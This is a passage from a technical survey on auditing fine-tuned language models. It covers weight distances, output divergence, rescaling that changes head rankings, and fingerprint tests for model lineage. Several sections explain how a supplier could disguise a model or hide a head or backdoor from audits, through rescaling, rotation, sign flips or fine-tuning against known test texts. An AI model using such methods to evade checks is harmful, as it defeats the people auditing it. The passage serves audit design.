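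The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain because another table in the paper gives the model's score before training as 88.2%. But the average over six math tests in that table also rose, from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning. An auditor can infer little about the diff from the number of trained parameters, because thirteen parameters can change every entry of every adapted matrix. The share of weights changed could therefore be close to 100%.

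### Sparse updates and number formats

Reinforcement learning often appears to leave most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The figure was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by applying more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

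The changed weights were spread over nearly all matrices, and the diffs had 99.2–99.8% of the maximum possible rank in the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report it. They then repeated two training runs, updating only the minority of weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched or exceeded the originals on average, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights were identical to those of the originals.

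The size of this minority depends on the tolerance for treating two weights as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues counted weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, so a weight could grow tenfold, from 0.000001 to 0.00001, and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead used a relative tolerance that amounts to exact equality in bfloat16. They found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. In one comparison of two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base to similar accuracy in math, supervised fine-tuning had changed 81% of the weights and reinforcement learning 32%, so the share of weights changed did not track what the models had learned to do.

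Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights in which small steps accumulate, but the published file contains only values rounded to bfloat16. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If each training step moves a weight by 0.000001, it can take around 60 steps in the same direction before the rounded value changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained with such a 32-bit copy, over 99.4% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

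When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They conclude that reinforcement learning consistently makes larger changes in some regions of the weights and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise finds fewer changed weights after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, whichever reinforcement learning algorithm the developers used. But it finds most of the changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly.

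The positions of changed weights also depend on the choice of coordinates. Zhu and colleagues found that separate training runs from one base model tend to change the same weights. When they rotated the value and output matrices or reordered the heads in two layers before training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in all the others. They take this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates. However, moving the weights to new positions would alone reduce the overlap, unless one maps the positions back before comparing them.

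A measure free of coordinate effects can still miss small weight updates that greatly change behavior. Zhu and colleagues found that the singular values of weight matrices, which rotations do not change, were almost identical before and after reinforcement learning, although the models had become much better at reasoning.

### Distance after alignment

The obvious repair for relative distance is to align the models first. If θ is the base and θ′ the fine-tuned model, the aligned distance is

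min over g of ‖g·θ′ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖

where g runs over all function-preserving transformations. This removes the term W(g − I), up to rounding, if the alignment succeeds. When the search stops at a poor match, the result is too high, so an auditor can only read it as an upper limit on the true minimum.

Aligned distance still depends on the coordinates of the base. Suppose the base is the two-unit network with its first unit scaled by 10, with weights (20, −1, 0.1, 3), and an edit sets the 0.1 to 0. The network then outputs 0 for all positive inputs, but the relative distance is only 0.1/20.25, or about 0.005. If the base had first been balanced to (√2, −√3, √2, √3), the same edit would set a weight of √2 to 0, for a relative distance of about 0.45. Scalings and other invertible matrices cause this problem because they can change distances, whereas reorderings and rotations preserve them. The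 base should therefore be balanced before distances from it are measured.

Even with these precautions, the measure counts all remaining directions equally, so a diff in a direction where F is large gets the same value as a diff of the same length in a direction where F is close to zero.

### Divergence between outputs

A function-space distance compares what the models compute. For language models, the usual choice is the average of

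KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(token) · log(p₀(token) / p(token))

over a stated set of inputs, where p₀ and p are the next-token probabilities of the base and the fine-tuned model. If the base gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The divergence needs no alignment and is exactly 0 for a disguised copy, apart from rounding.

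Some evidence suggests that this measure tracks side effects better than weight measures do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks and measured forgetting, the drop in their scores on unrelated tests. The divergence on the new task's inputs explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models with 3 billion parameters. The size, sparsity and rank of the weight changes did not consistently track forgetting. The researchers also built training labels for the image task that kept the divergence as small as possible, and supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

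The relationship is weaker in other settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across several models, methods and datasets, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 27% of the variation. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The paper estimates divergence from only 100 examples, which may partly explain the weaker correlation.

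The main limitation is that the result depends on the inputs chosen. Suppose a backdoor changes the outputs by 10 nats when a trigger is present and not at all otherwise. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the average divergence is 0.00001 nats, and an auditor would need about 3 million random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. Behavior that occurs on only a few kinds of question would also disappear in the average, so the auditor should report the largest values along with the mean.

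A small divergence per token can add up over a long answer. At 0.01 nats per token, the total over 500 tokens is 5 nats. Divergence also doesn't measure importance, since a trivial change of format, such as always starting with a greeting, can raise the average much more than replacing one digit in a dosage.

### The European Commission's compute criterion

European regulators use compute, rather than weights or outputs, to measure how much a model has been modified. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model can become the provider of a new model, with legal duties of its own. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations,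 or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk.

Fine-tuning compute does not depend on the coordinates used to represent the weights, and disguising a model with function-preserving transformations requires no training. But compute does not measure how much a modification affects the model. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 insecure coding answers uses a minute fraction of its original training compute, and directly editing a few critical weights requires no training. An auditor also cannot determine from the weights how much compute was used, so checking it requires the developer's records. The compute threshold helps decide who has legal duties, but a modification below it can still change the model substantially.

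### What a claim of small change must specify

Anyone who states that a fine-tune changed a model little should give enough detail for another auditor to repeat the measurement:

- the exact base checkpoint, the number format of both files, and any tolerance for treating weights as equal
- which symmetries the auditor removed, by what method, and whether the base was balanced first
- the formula for the distance, how it combines tensors, and the largest value in any single tensor
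- the inputs for comparing outputs, the direction of the divergence, and whether the figure is per token or per answer
- a comparison that gives the number a scale, such as the distance of a known harmless fine-tune from the same base

A usable claim might read: "After we folded the normalization gains and matched heads and hidden units to the base, the relative distance averaged 0.015 and was at most 0.03 in any tensor. On 10,000 listed customer-service prompts, the mean divergence from the base was 0.02 nats per token, and the highest for any prompt was 0.4." Another auditor could check these figures, and a buyer who planned to use the model for medical questions would know that the test did not cover them.

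## Component rankings and internal directions that depend on coordinates

Many audits look for important parts of a model, such as the attention heads behind an unwanted behavior or a direction in activation space that represents a concept like refusal. These searches depend on coordinates, just as distances do. If an auditor ranks heads by a score that a function-preserving transformation can change, two equivalent models can give different rankings.

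### How rescaling changes a head's score

Engineers often rank components by the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights. If the gradient is large, a small change in those weights would change the loss a lot, and engineers take this as a sign that the component is important. They use these scores to decide which heads to prune, or remove, to make the model smaller.

Replacing a head's query matrix Q with cQ and its key matrix K with K/c leaves every output unchanged but, as noted earlier, rescales the two gradients in opposite directions. Adding a small matrix E to the new query matrix has the same effect as adding E/c to the old one:

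(cQ + E)ᵀ(K/c) = (Q + E/c)ᵀK

The gradient for the queries is therefore 1/c times what it was. By the same argument, the gradient for the keys is c times what it was. If the two gradients originally had norms a and b, their joint norm S, which serves as the head's score, is now given by

S² = a²/c² + b²c²

This score has a minimum of √(2ab) but no maximum. For example, suppose one head has gradient norms 3 and 4, for a score of 5, and another has norms 1 and 1, for a score of 1.41. Scaling the second head by c = 10 changes its norms to 0.1 and 10 and raises its score to 10, so it now ranks first.

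Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads without changing the model's function. Kim picks target scores in the desired order, all above the largest of the heads' minimum scores, and solves for each head's c. The proof requires that both gradients of every head are nonzero and that each head can be scaled independently, so in grouped-query attention the theorem applies to groups of heads that share keys. Kim also used this method on DistilBERT, a small text classifier, to exactly reverse the ranking of a layer's 12 heads without changing any prediction. Rescaling can't lower a head's score below its minimum, but someone who wants to hide the head from this kind of audit can raise all the other scores above it.

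### Equivalent models that lead to different decisions

Kim turns this observation into a test for any gradient-based score:

1. Choose an exact function-preserving transformation and apply it at several strengths.
2. Check that the outputs match up to rounding, and discard the test if they don't.
3. Compute the scores in both versions and compare the rankings.
4. Make the decision that depends on the scores, such as which heads to prune, and compare the resulting models.
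5. Repeat the comparison with a score that the transformation cannot change.

Kim ran 66 such tests on the attention layers of text classifiers trained for English language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Each test rescaled either the query-key or the value-output pairs in one layer of 12 heads, by factors from 0.125 to 10. No predictions changed, but the median overlap between the three top-ranked heads before and after was only one in three, the same as between two random choices of three heads from 12. Agreement was higher in a larger series of tests on DistilBERT, where the mean overlap was 0.51 with factors from 0.125 to 10 and 0.79 with factors from 0.5 to 2, compared with 0.25 for random choices.

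In Kim's tests on GLUE tasks, the largest effect on accuracy was in ELECTRA, a text classifier that labels 95.18% of movie-review sentences correctly as positive or negative. Kim made an equivalent version by rescaling queries and keys in every layer, then removed the 22 lowest-scoring of the model's 144 heads from each version. Eighteen of the removed heads were the same in both. Accuracy fell to 50.92%, close to chance, in the original and to 94.84% in the rescaled version. Pruning removed every head in the last layer of the original but left two of them in the rescaled version.

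Milder rescaling, by factors from 0.5 to 2, can also change the accuracy of a pruned model. Pruning the lowest-scoring heads of a RoBERTa model trained to recognize paraphrases gave accuracies that differed by 17.89 percentage points depending on the scaling. On movie reviews, rescaling changed which heads were pruned but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

All these differences appeared after Kim deliberately rescaled the models. Kim also measured eight public checkpoints as released and found that balancing their paired matrices would require rescaling them by factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. These factors change a gradient norm by at most about 20%, so only heads with fairly close scores could swap ranks. Kim recommends treating a score as unreliable for ordinary checkpoints if it fails under factors from 0.5 to 2, but that range is much wider than the one Kim measured.

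### Scores that survive rescaling

An auditor can avoid the problem by balancing the weights first or by choosing a different score. The options differ in how much work they take and which transformations they can handle.

| Method | Transformations it handles | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each head and measure how the outputs change | Any change of basis within a head | One forward pass per head |
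| Multiply each matrix's gradient norm by its weight norm | Scaling of whole matrices | Almost none |
| Balance the paired matrices, then use the raw gradient | Scaling of whole matrices | Computing the norms |
| Divide each squared gradient by its average over examples | Scaling of individual weights, approximately | A separate gradient for each example |
| Compute the gradient with respect to the product of two matrices | Any invertible matrix between them | Solving two small systems of equations |

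The first three methods gave the same top three heads in both versions in all 66 tests. Removing heads is the most direct check, but an auditor would have to run the test set once per head, or 1,024 times for LLaMA-2 7B. The last method restricts the gradient to matrices of the same rank as the product. It works for LoRA adapters and value-output pairs, but not for queries and keys with rotary embeddings, because their loss depends on more than one product. It also gives a single score for the whole product, so it cannot rank the adapter's individual components.

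Those components are themselves arbitrary. An adapter BA of rank r is a sum of r parts, each made from one column of B and one row of A, and a change of basis produces different parts with the same sum. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). It is also the sum of a matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 0) and one with rows (0, −10) and (0, 1). Deleting the first part changes the product by 1 in the first case and by about 10 in the second. Kim proves that this change can be any size from the product's smallest nonzero singular value upward. An auditor who reports that a behavior sits in "component 3" of an adapter therefore has to say which basis they used.

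Gradients with respect to the model's input need no correction, because they depend only on the function the model computes. But a score that does not depend on coordinates can still be a poor guide to importance. In all 14 of Kim's whole-model tests on GLUE, balancing ensured that both versions of each model lost the same heads, but losing those heads could still reduce accuracy.

### Cosines at keys and in the residual stream

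In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu apply the same reasoning to directions inside a model. Their principle is that if a function-preserving transformation changes a quantity computed from a model's internal activations, the quantity describes the parameterization and not the model. Whether such a transformation changes the cosine between two activation vectors depends on where in the model the auditor measures it.

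Cosines between keys depend on the choice of coordinates, even with rotary embeddings. Suppose a head has two rotary planes and two of its keys are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), which are perpendicular. Multiplying the first plane of every key by 3 and dividing the first plane of every query by 3 leaves all attention scores unchanged, but the keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. This rescaling also changes key norms and the principal directions of a set of keys.

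This has a practical consequence for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding the stored keys of some earlier tokens, which it selects by their cosines with other keys. Two equivalent models can therefore discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works well, only that these cosines explain the model's computation. They propose a distance that equivalent models share:

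d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂)

Here Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q that the model produces. The distance is the root-mean-square change in attention score when one key replaces the other. In the example, the keys differ by 2 in the third coordinate, so their distance is twice the root mean square of the queries' third coordinate. The rescaling doesn't change this distance.

Cosines in the residual stream are safer. Changes of basis inside a head do not affect the stream. In a model with RMSNorm, the transformations that do affect it are rotations, reorderings and multiplication by a single positive number, which all preserve cosines. A statement about one coordinate of the stream, such as "coordinate 700 is unusually large", can become false after a rotation. In models with LayerNorm, the auditor should also subtract each vector's average before computing cosines, because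 adding the same number to every coordinate of the stream does not affect the output but can change the cosines. Cosines between vectors taken just after the normalization gains are not safe, since anyone can move scale from the gains into the next matrices.

The cosine between a probe and a steering vector can depend on the choice of coordinates. A probe is a linear classifier that reads a property from activations, and a steering vector is a vector that researchers add to activations to change the model's behavior. If the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix M, an equivalent steering vector is also multiplied by M, but an equivalent probe is multiplied by the transpose of M's inverse. These two matrices are the same when M is a rotation, so the cosine is well defined in the residual stream but generally not for queries and keys, where M need not be a rotation.

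### The earlier argument about flat minima

The same objection arose earlier in research on generalization, which is how well a model performs on data it was not trained on. A long-standing hypothesis holds that a network generalizes better when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, than in a sharp one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, by common measures, without changing the function it computes.

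For example, a relu unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, both positive, trained to output 1 for the input 1, has loss (ab − 1)². The loss is zero whenever ab = 1, and its largest curvature there, a standard measure of sharpness, is 2(a² + b²). The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the curvature is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Dinh and colleagues also showed that a measure based on volume rates all minima as equally flat, because the region of low loss around any minimum extends along the orbit and has infinite volume.

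They acknowledged that among the minima that ordinary training finds, flatter ones tended to generalize better. Later evidence is mixed. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) found a strong correlation between sharpness and loss on new data for three datasets of small images. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even sharpness measures designed to withstand rescaling predicted generalization poorly across a wider range of models, with an especially low correlation for vision transformers.

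Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that existing sharpness measures fail on transformers because they don't account for the larger symmetries of attention, and they define a measure that removes these too. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves a link between flatness and generalization after symmetries are removed. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) instead combines ordinary sharpness with the norm of the weights, because simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other. This research suggests that a score that depends on coordinates can still predict well in some settings, and that removing the dependence doesn't guarantee good predictions.

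### Whether trained models share habitual coordinates

One reply to these objections is that auditors rarely encounter arbitrary points on an orbit. Developers start training from similar random weights and use similar optimizers, so their models may end up in similar coordinates. A score that depends on coordinates could then work well in practice. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained checkpoint is a fact about that checkpoint, but researchers would have to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

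The narrow range of balancing factors in public checkpoints supports the reply. Kim also fine-tuned DistilBERT for three epochs, and the median and maximum imbalance between paired matrices stayed the same to three decimal places, as expected from the conserved quantities of gradient flow.

The original coordinates also gave better rankings in two of Kim's pruning experiments. Both experiments removed the highest-scoring heads, so a larger drop in accuracy means that the ranking had found more important heads. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 98.51% to 15.75% with the ranking from the original coordinates, but only to 89.62% with the ranking from strongly rescaled ones. Removing 28 heads in four rounds from the RoBERTa paraphrase model reduced its accuracy from 91.18% to 68.63% in the original coordinates and to 82.11% in the rescaled ones. Balancing either version first also gave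 68.63%.

ELECTRA is a counterexample. The ranking from the original coordinates marked some heads as expendable that the model needed. Balancing would probably not have prevented this, because the model's queries and keys were already nearly balanced. Gradient size was a bad guide to which heads this model could lose.

The evidence for habitual coordinates also covers only the overall scale of paired matrices. Kim did not measure how much each direction within a head is stretched, which affects cosines between keys. An auditor who wants to report these cosines can first choose coordinates in which QQᵀ = KKᵀ or, with rotary embeddings, in which queries and keys have equal norms in every plane. The only changes of coordinates then possible are rotations and reflections, which leave cosines unchanged.

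Habit offers no protection when a supplier may have rescaled the model, whether to hide something or to prepare it for quantization. Auditors can then balance the model or use an invariant score. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, gives an example of an invariant score that needs no data. It measures how much a head's query-key product changes with the distance between tokens:

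ρ = average over offsets τ of ‖Qᵀ(R(τ) − I)K‖² / ‖QᵀK‖²

R(τ) is the rotation that the rotary embedding applies at offset τ. A low ρ means position has little influence on the head's attention scores. Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head acts as an induction head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ, and in TinyLlama they were among the lowest 7%.

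A low ρ narrows the search for induction heads but is not enough to identify them, since many other heads also have low values. The score is invariant only to changes of basis inside the head. Moving scale between the normalization gains and the query and key matrices changes both norms in the formula, so an auditor who compares ρ across models should fold the gains into these matrices first.

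## Testing whether one model descends from another

A lineage test checks whether two models inherited weights from a common source. Researchers have handled parameter symmetries more fully here than in other weight audits, because anyone who passes off a copied model as original has a reason to use these symmetries to disguise it. Some tests compare quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged. Others use the symmetry as evidence. Because the order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary, two models that share an order probably inherited it from the same source.

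### Why singular values survive a disguise

For one attention layer, let M be the sum of the query-key products QᵀK of all its heads. Several transformations change the query and key matrices but not the singular values of M:

- A change of basis inside a head cancels in that head's product, so M stays the same.
- Reordering the heads only changes the order of the sum.
- Rotating or reordering the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix U replaces Q with QUᵀ and K with KUᵀ, so M becomes UMUᵀ.

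A rotation U does not change the singular values of M. If M has the singular value decomposition EΣFᵀ, then UMUᵀ = (UE)Σ(UF)ᵀ. The columns of UE and UF are still perpendicular unit vectors, so this is also a singular value decomposition, with the same Σ. The same argument applies to the value-output product OV, which the rotation changes to UOVUᵀ.

Singular values are also robust to fine-tuning. By Weyl's inequality, adding a matrix Δ to M moves each singular value of M by at most the largest singular value of Δ.

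The singular values of M can change when scale moves between the normalization gains and the matrices that follow them. Multiplying the gains by a diagonal matrix D and compensating in the next matrices turns M into D⁻¹MD⁻¹. If M is the 2 × 2 identity and D doubles only the first gain, the singular values change from 1 and 1 to 1 and 0.25. An auditor can prevent this by folding the gains into Q and K before computing M.

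Singular values discard most of the information in a layer, including the singular vectors, which determine what the layer attends to. In LLaMA-2 7B, M has 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) both have singular values 2 and 1. But when a token with vector (1, 0) attends to another token with the same vector, the score is 2 under the first matrix and 0 under the second. Adding up the heads also hides what each head does, and with rotary embeddings M describes only the scores at offset 0.

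Different models can therefore have the same singular values, and unrelated models may have similar ones. For example, two large matrices of independent random numbers have almost identical singular values if they have the same shape and scale. The fingerprint distinguishes models only as far as training changes these values differently in each.

### Four fingerprints compared

Later methods are usually compared with HuRef (Zeng et al., 2024), which computes two scores. The first is the cosine similarity between the models' weights, which reordering the weights destroys. The second compares products such as XᵀQᵀKX, where the columns of X are the embeddings of selected tokens. Rotating the stream turns X into UX, but the rotations cancel in the product and leave it unchanged. The product also keeps information about directions that singular values lose.

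This second score has two weaknesses. First, a copied model can be disguised. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rotated the stream of LLaMA-2 7B and replaced its normalization gains, adjusting the next matrices to compensate. The similarity between the disguised model and the original fell from 1 to between 0.08 and 0.10, no higher than for some independently trained models. Second, an accuser can choose the tokens. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, raised the similarity between LLaMA-2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% by searching for suitable tokens, without changing either model.

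*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares singular values, which avoids having to choose tokens. Its method, GhostSpec, takes the largest singular values of the query-key and value-output products, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences between the two models. If the models have different numbers of layers, GhostSpec pairs the layers in order and adds a penalty for each layer it skips.

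SELF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the eigenvalues of the query-key products in the first eight layers as well as their singular values. The same transformations preserve the eigenvalues, which can distinguish matrices that have the same singular values. In the example above, the eigenvalues are 2 and 1 for one matrix and about 1.41 and −1.41 for the other. Zhang and colleagues also tried value-output products, but with these, some unrelated models were closer than some related ones.

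GhostSpec and SELF both compute their fingerprints from the stored attention matrices without first folding in the gains, so the change of gains that defeats HuRef should also distort these fingerprints.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, proposed TrFP, which requires running the model. Let h_l be the residual stream at the last token of a text after l blocks. For each of 200 texts and each block, TrFP records three numbers:

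- the size of the block's update relative to the stream, ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖
- the change in this ratio since the previous block
- the total distance from the start, ‖h_{l+1} − h_0‖

It then subtracts the average over texts at each depth, divides by the overall spread, and compares two models by cosine similarity. Rotations preserve all three numbers, and dividing by the spread removes any uniform scaling. Moving scale out of the gains doesn't affect the stream. So in a model with RMSNorm, none of the symmetries described earlier changes TrFP, apart from rounding.

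The table compares the methods on reordered copies and on Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from LLaMA-2 7B through about 700 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train LLaMA-2 itself. The reordering tests used different models, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Fingerprint | Reordered copy | Llemma | Unrelated models | Rule for "related" |
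|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef, weight cosine | 0.04–0.09 | 0.51 | 0.03 on average | at least 0.5 |
| HuRef, invariant products | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 on average | at least 0.5 |
| GhostSpec | 0.976 | 0.953 | 0.00 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.50 for OPT-6.7B | tuned on the test pairs |
| SELF (a distance) | 0.005 | 12.7 | 34.5 or more | below 24 |
| TrFP | 0.997 | 0.9995 | 0.25 on average | at least 0.5 |

GhostSpec's formula gives about 0.976 even for an exact copy, so its reordered copy has the highest possible score. The HuRef figures come from Tang and colleagues, and some differ from other published values. For Llemma's weight cosine, Tang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report 0.51, but Zhang and colleagues give 0.01, which they took from an earlier paper. In all three studies, heavy training greatly lowers this score, while the newer methods still recognize Llemma.

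The accuracy figures for GhostSpec and SELF are probably too high. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy on the same 55 pairs of models they used to choose the best threshold. Zhang and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy on a benchmark of 65 models, but their distance threshold of 24 was the one with the highest accuracy on that benchmark. One pruned descendant of LLaMA-2 7B had a distance of 23.25, just under the threshold.

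Tang and colleagues instead kept a threshold from earlier work, and TrFP classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly. But the unrelated pairs came from only seven model families, which can form only 21 pairs of families. Zero errors in 21 independent comparisons would still allow a false-positive rate of up to 13%, at 95% confidence.

TrFP also depends on keeping its texts secret. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models to evade the test on known texts, the similarity on those texts fell almost to −1, but it stayed above 0.5 on a private set. A neutral auditor would therefore have to hold the texts to keep the accused developer from seeing them in advance.

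Comparing activations more directly produces many false positives. REEF, a 2025 method, measures how similarly two models arrange the same 200 texts in activation space. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, it classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related. Part of the problem was the similarity formula, which gave 0.976 for two sets of independent random vectors with 8,192 coordinates. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001 but still gave an average similarity of 0.69 among seven unrelated language models. Models trained on similar text apparently learn to arrange it in similar ways, even if they share no weights.

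### Exact p-values from reordered copies

A p-value is the probability of a similarity at least as high as the observed one if the models are unrelated. None of the fingerprints above provides one. Zhu and colleagues obtain p-values by using reordered copies of a model as the comparison group. They test the hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. The procedure is:

1. Compute any measure of similarity between the two models, such as the distance between their weights.
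2. Make 99 copies of the first model, each with its hidden units and residual stream coordinates in a new random order and the compensating changes elsewhere.
3. Compute the similarity between each copy and the second model.
4. Rank the original among all 100. If it is the most similar, the p-value is 0.01.

The copies are a fair comparison because training does not depend on the order of the units. The initial weights are drawn at random from the same distribution for every unit in a layer, and standard optimizers apply the same rule to all units. If the initial weights had been in a different order, training would have produced the same final model in that order. Each copy was therefore as likely to be the real model as any other, a property statisticians call exchangeability. If the second model is independent, the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the p-value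 is exact.

This guarantee requires no assumptions about the second model, so a developer can test a suspect model without trusting whoever supplied it. The guarantee would fail if the first model's training treated units differently according to their position, for example by giving each its own learning rate.

With 99 copies, the p-value cannot go below 0.01. A faster version matches the units of each MLP by cosine similarity, using linear assignment, and computes the rank correlation between the matching and the original order. If the models are independent, the matching is a random order. An MLP of LLaMA-2 7B has 11,008 units, so the correlation would then typically be within about 0.01 of zero, and a correlation of 0.05 would give a p-value below one in ten million. Because the units of each MLP can be reordered separately, the p-values of different blocks are independent, and Fisher's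 method can combine them into one.

Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as LLaMA-2 7B. The faster version gave p-values too small for the software to represent for all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma. The p-values for the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descends from LLaMA-2 70B.

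Output probabilities were a poor guide to lineage in the same experiment. CodeLlama descends from LLaMA-2 7B, but its outputs differed more from LLaMA-2's than the outputs of two independently trained models did.

In a harder check, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data, but with different initial weights and a different order of examples. They compared the models at four points in training, using three order-based tests and the activation-matching test described below. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

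A high p-value does not rule out copying, because reordering the units of the copied model removes the evidence. The rotated and reordered copy of LLaMA-2 7B had a p-value of 0.52 in the test of matched weights, although it computed exactly the same function as the original.

### Matching activations when the coordinates differ

For disguised models, Zhu and colleagues use the fact that any reordering of a gated MLP's hidden units has to move the rows of the gate and up matrices together. They run both models on the same text and record each unit's gate and up outputs. Then they match units between the models twice, once using only the gate outputs and once using only the up outputs, and compute the rank correlation between the matchings.

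The test matches the two models' hidden units twice, once by their gate outputs and once by their up outputs. If one model descends from the other, both matchings find the same pairs, whatever order the units are in, whereas for independent models one matching should not predict the other. Rotating the residual stream or changing the normalization gains has no effect, because the hidden units still receive the same values. For the disguised copy of LLaMA-2 7B, the p-value was again too small for the software to represent.

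A supplier should still be able to defeat the published test simply by reversing the sign of every row of a gated MLP's up matrix and every column of its down matrix. This leaves the function unchanged because the MLP's output is linear in the up matrix. Each unit's up outputs then have a cosine of −1 with those of its true partner, so the matching avoids the correct pairs. Matching by the absolute value of the cosine would fix this.

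The test still worked against an attack that required more compute. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tune of LLaMA-2 7B, and replaced one MLP at a time with a new one twice as wide, trained from random weights to imitate the old one. For all 32 MLPs, the test linked the replacement to the corresponding MLP of LLaMA-2, with values of 10⁻²⁶ or less. The new units had apparently learned gate and up rows similar to those of the units they replaced.

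Zhu and colleagues used the same idea to extend the test to models without gated MLPs. They trained a gated MLP to imitate each model's first MLP, then compared the imitations. The test gave 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor.

Because the test works on single blocks, it can also show which parts of one model came from another. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks. The test matched all 28 blocks of the smaller model to blocks of the larger one and identified blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 as the ones Meta had removed. Meta had also cut each MLP from 14,336 units to 8,192, and in the first block the remaining units came from all parts of the original layer.

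This more flexible test lacks the guarantee of a true p-value, because no theorem shows that the two matchings are unrelated for independent models. Its result behaved like a p-value on the 141 independent pairs, but that is too few to show how often a value of 10⁻²⁶ occurs by chance. The test also requires running both models, and a positive result does not show which model is the parent, or whether both are fine-tunes of the same base.

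### The Solar Open dispute

In January 2026, the South Korean company Sionic AI publicly claimed that its competitor Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' LayerNorm weights (the normalization gains), without a baseline for comparison. Upstage responded with a public verification, and Sionic AI later revised its analysis.

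A cosine of 0.99 is normal for unrelated gains because nearly all gains are positive. Suppose two vectors have independent entries with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The product of two matching entries averages 1 × 1 = 1, and the square of an entry averages 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. The cosine is therefore about 1/1.01, or 0.99. More generally, if the standard deviation is c times the mean in both vectors and the correlation between them is r, then

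cosine ≈ (1 + rc²) / (1 + c²)

With c = 0.1, the cosine is 0.99 for unrelated vectors and 1 for identical ones, so all the evidence about lineage is within that 0.01 range.

Subtracting each vector's mean before computing the cosine gives the correlation r. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction and added two comparison models. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE is an independent Microsoft model with the same stream width.

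| Pair | Cosine of gains | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
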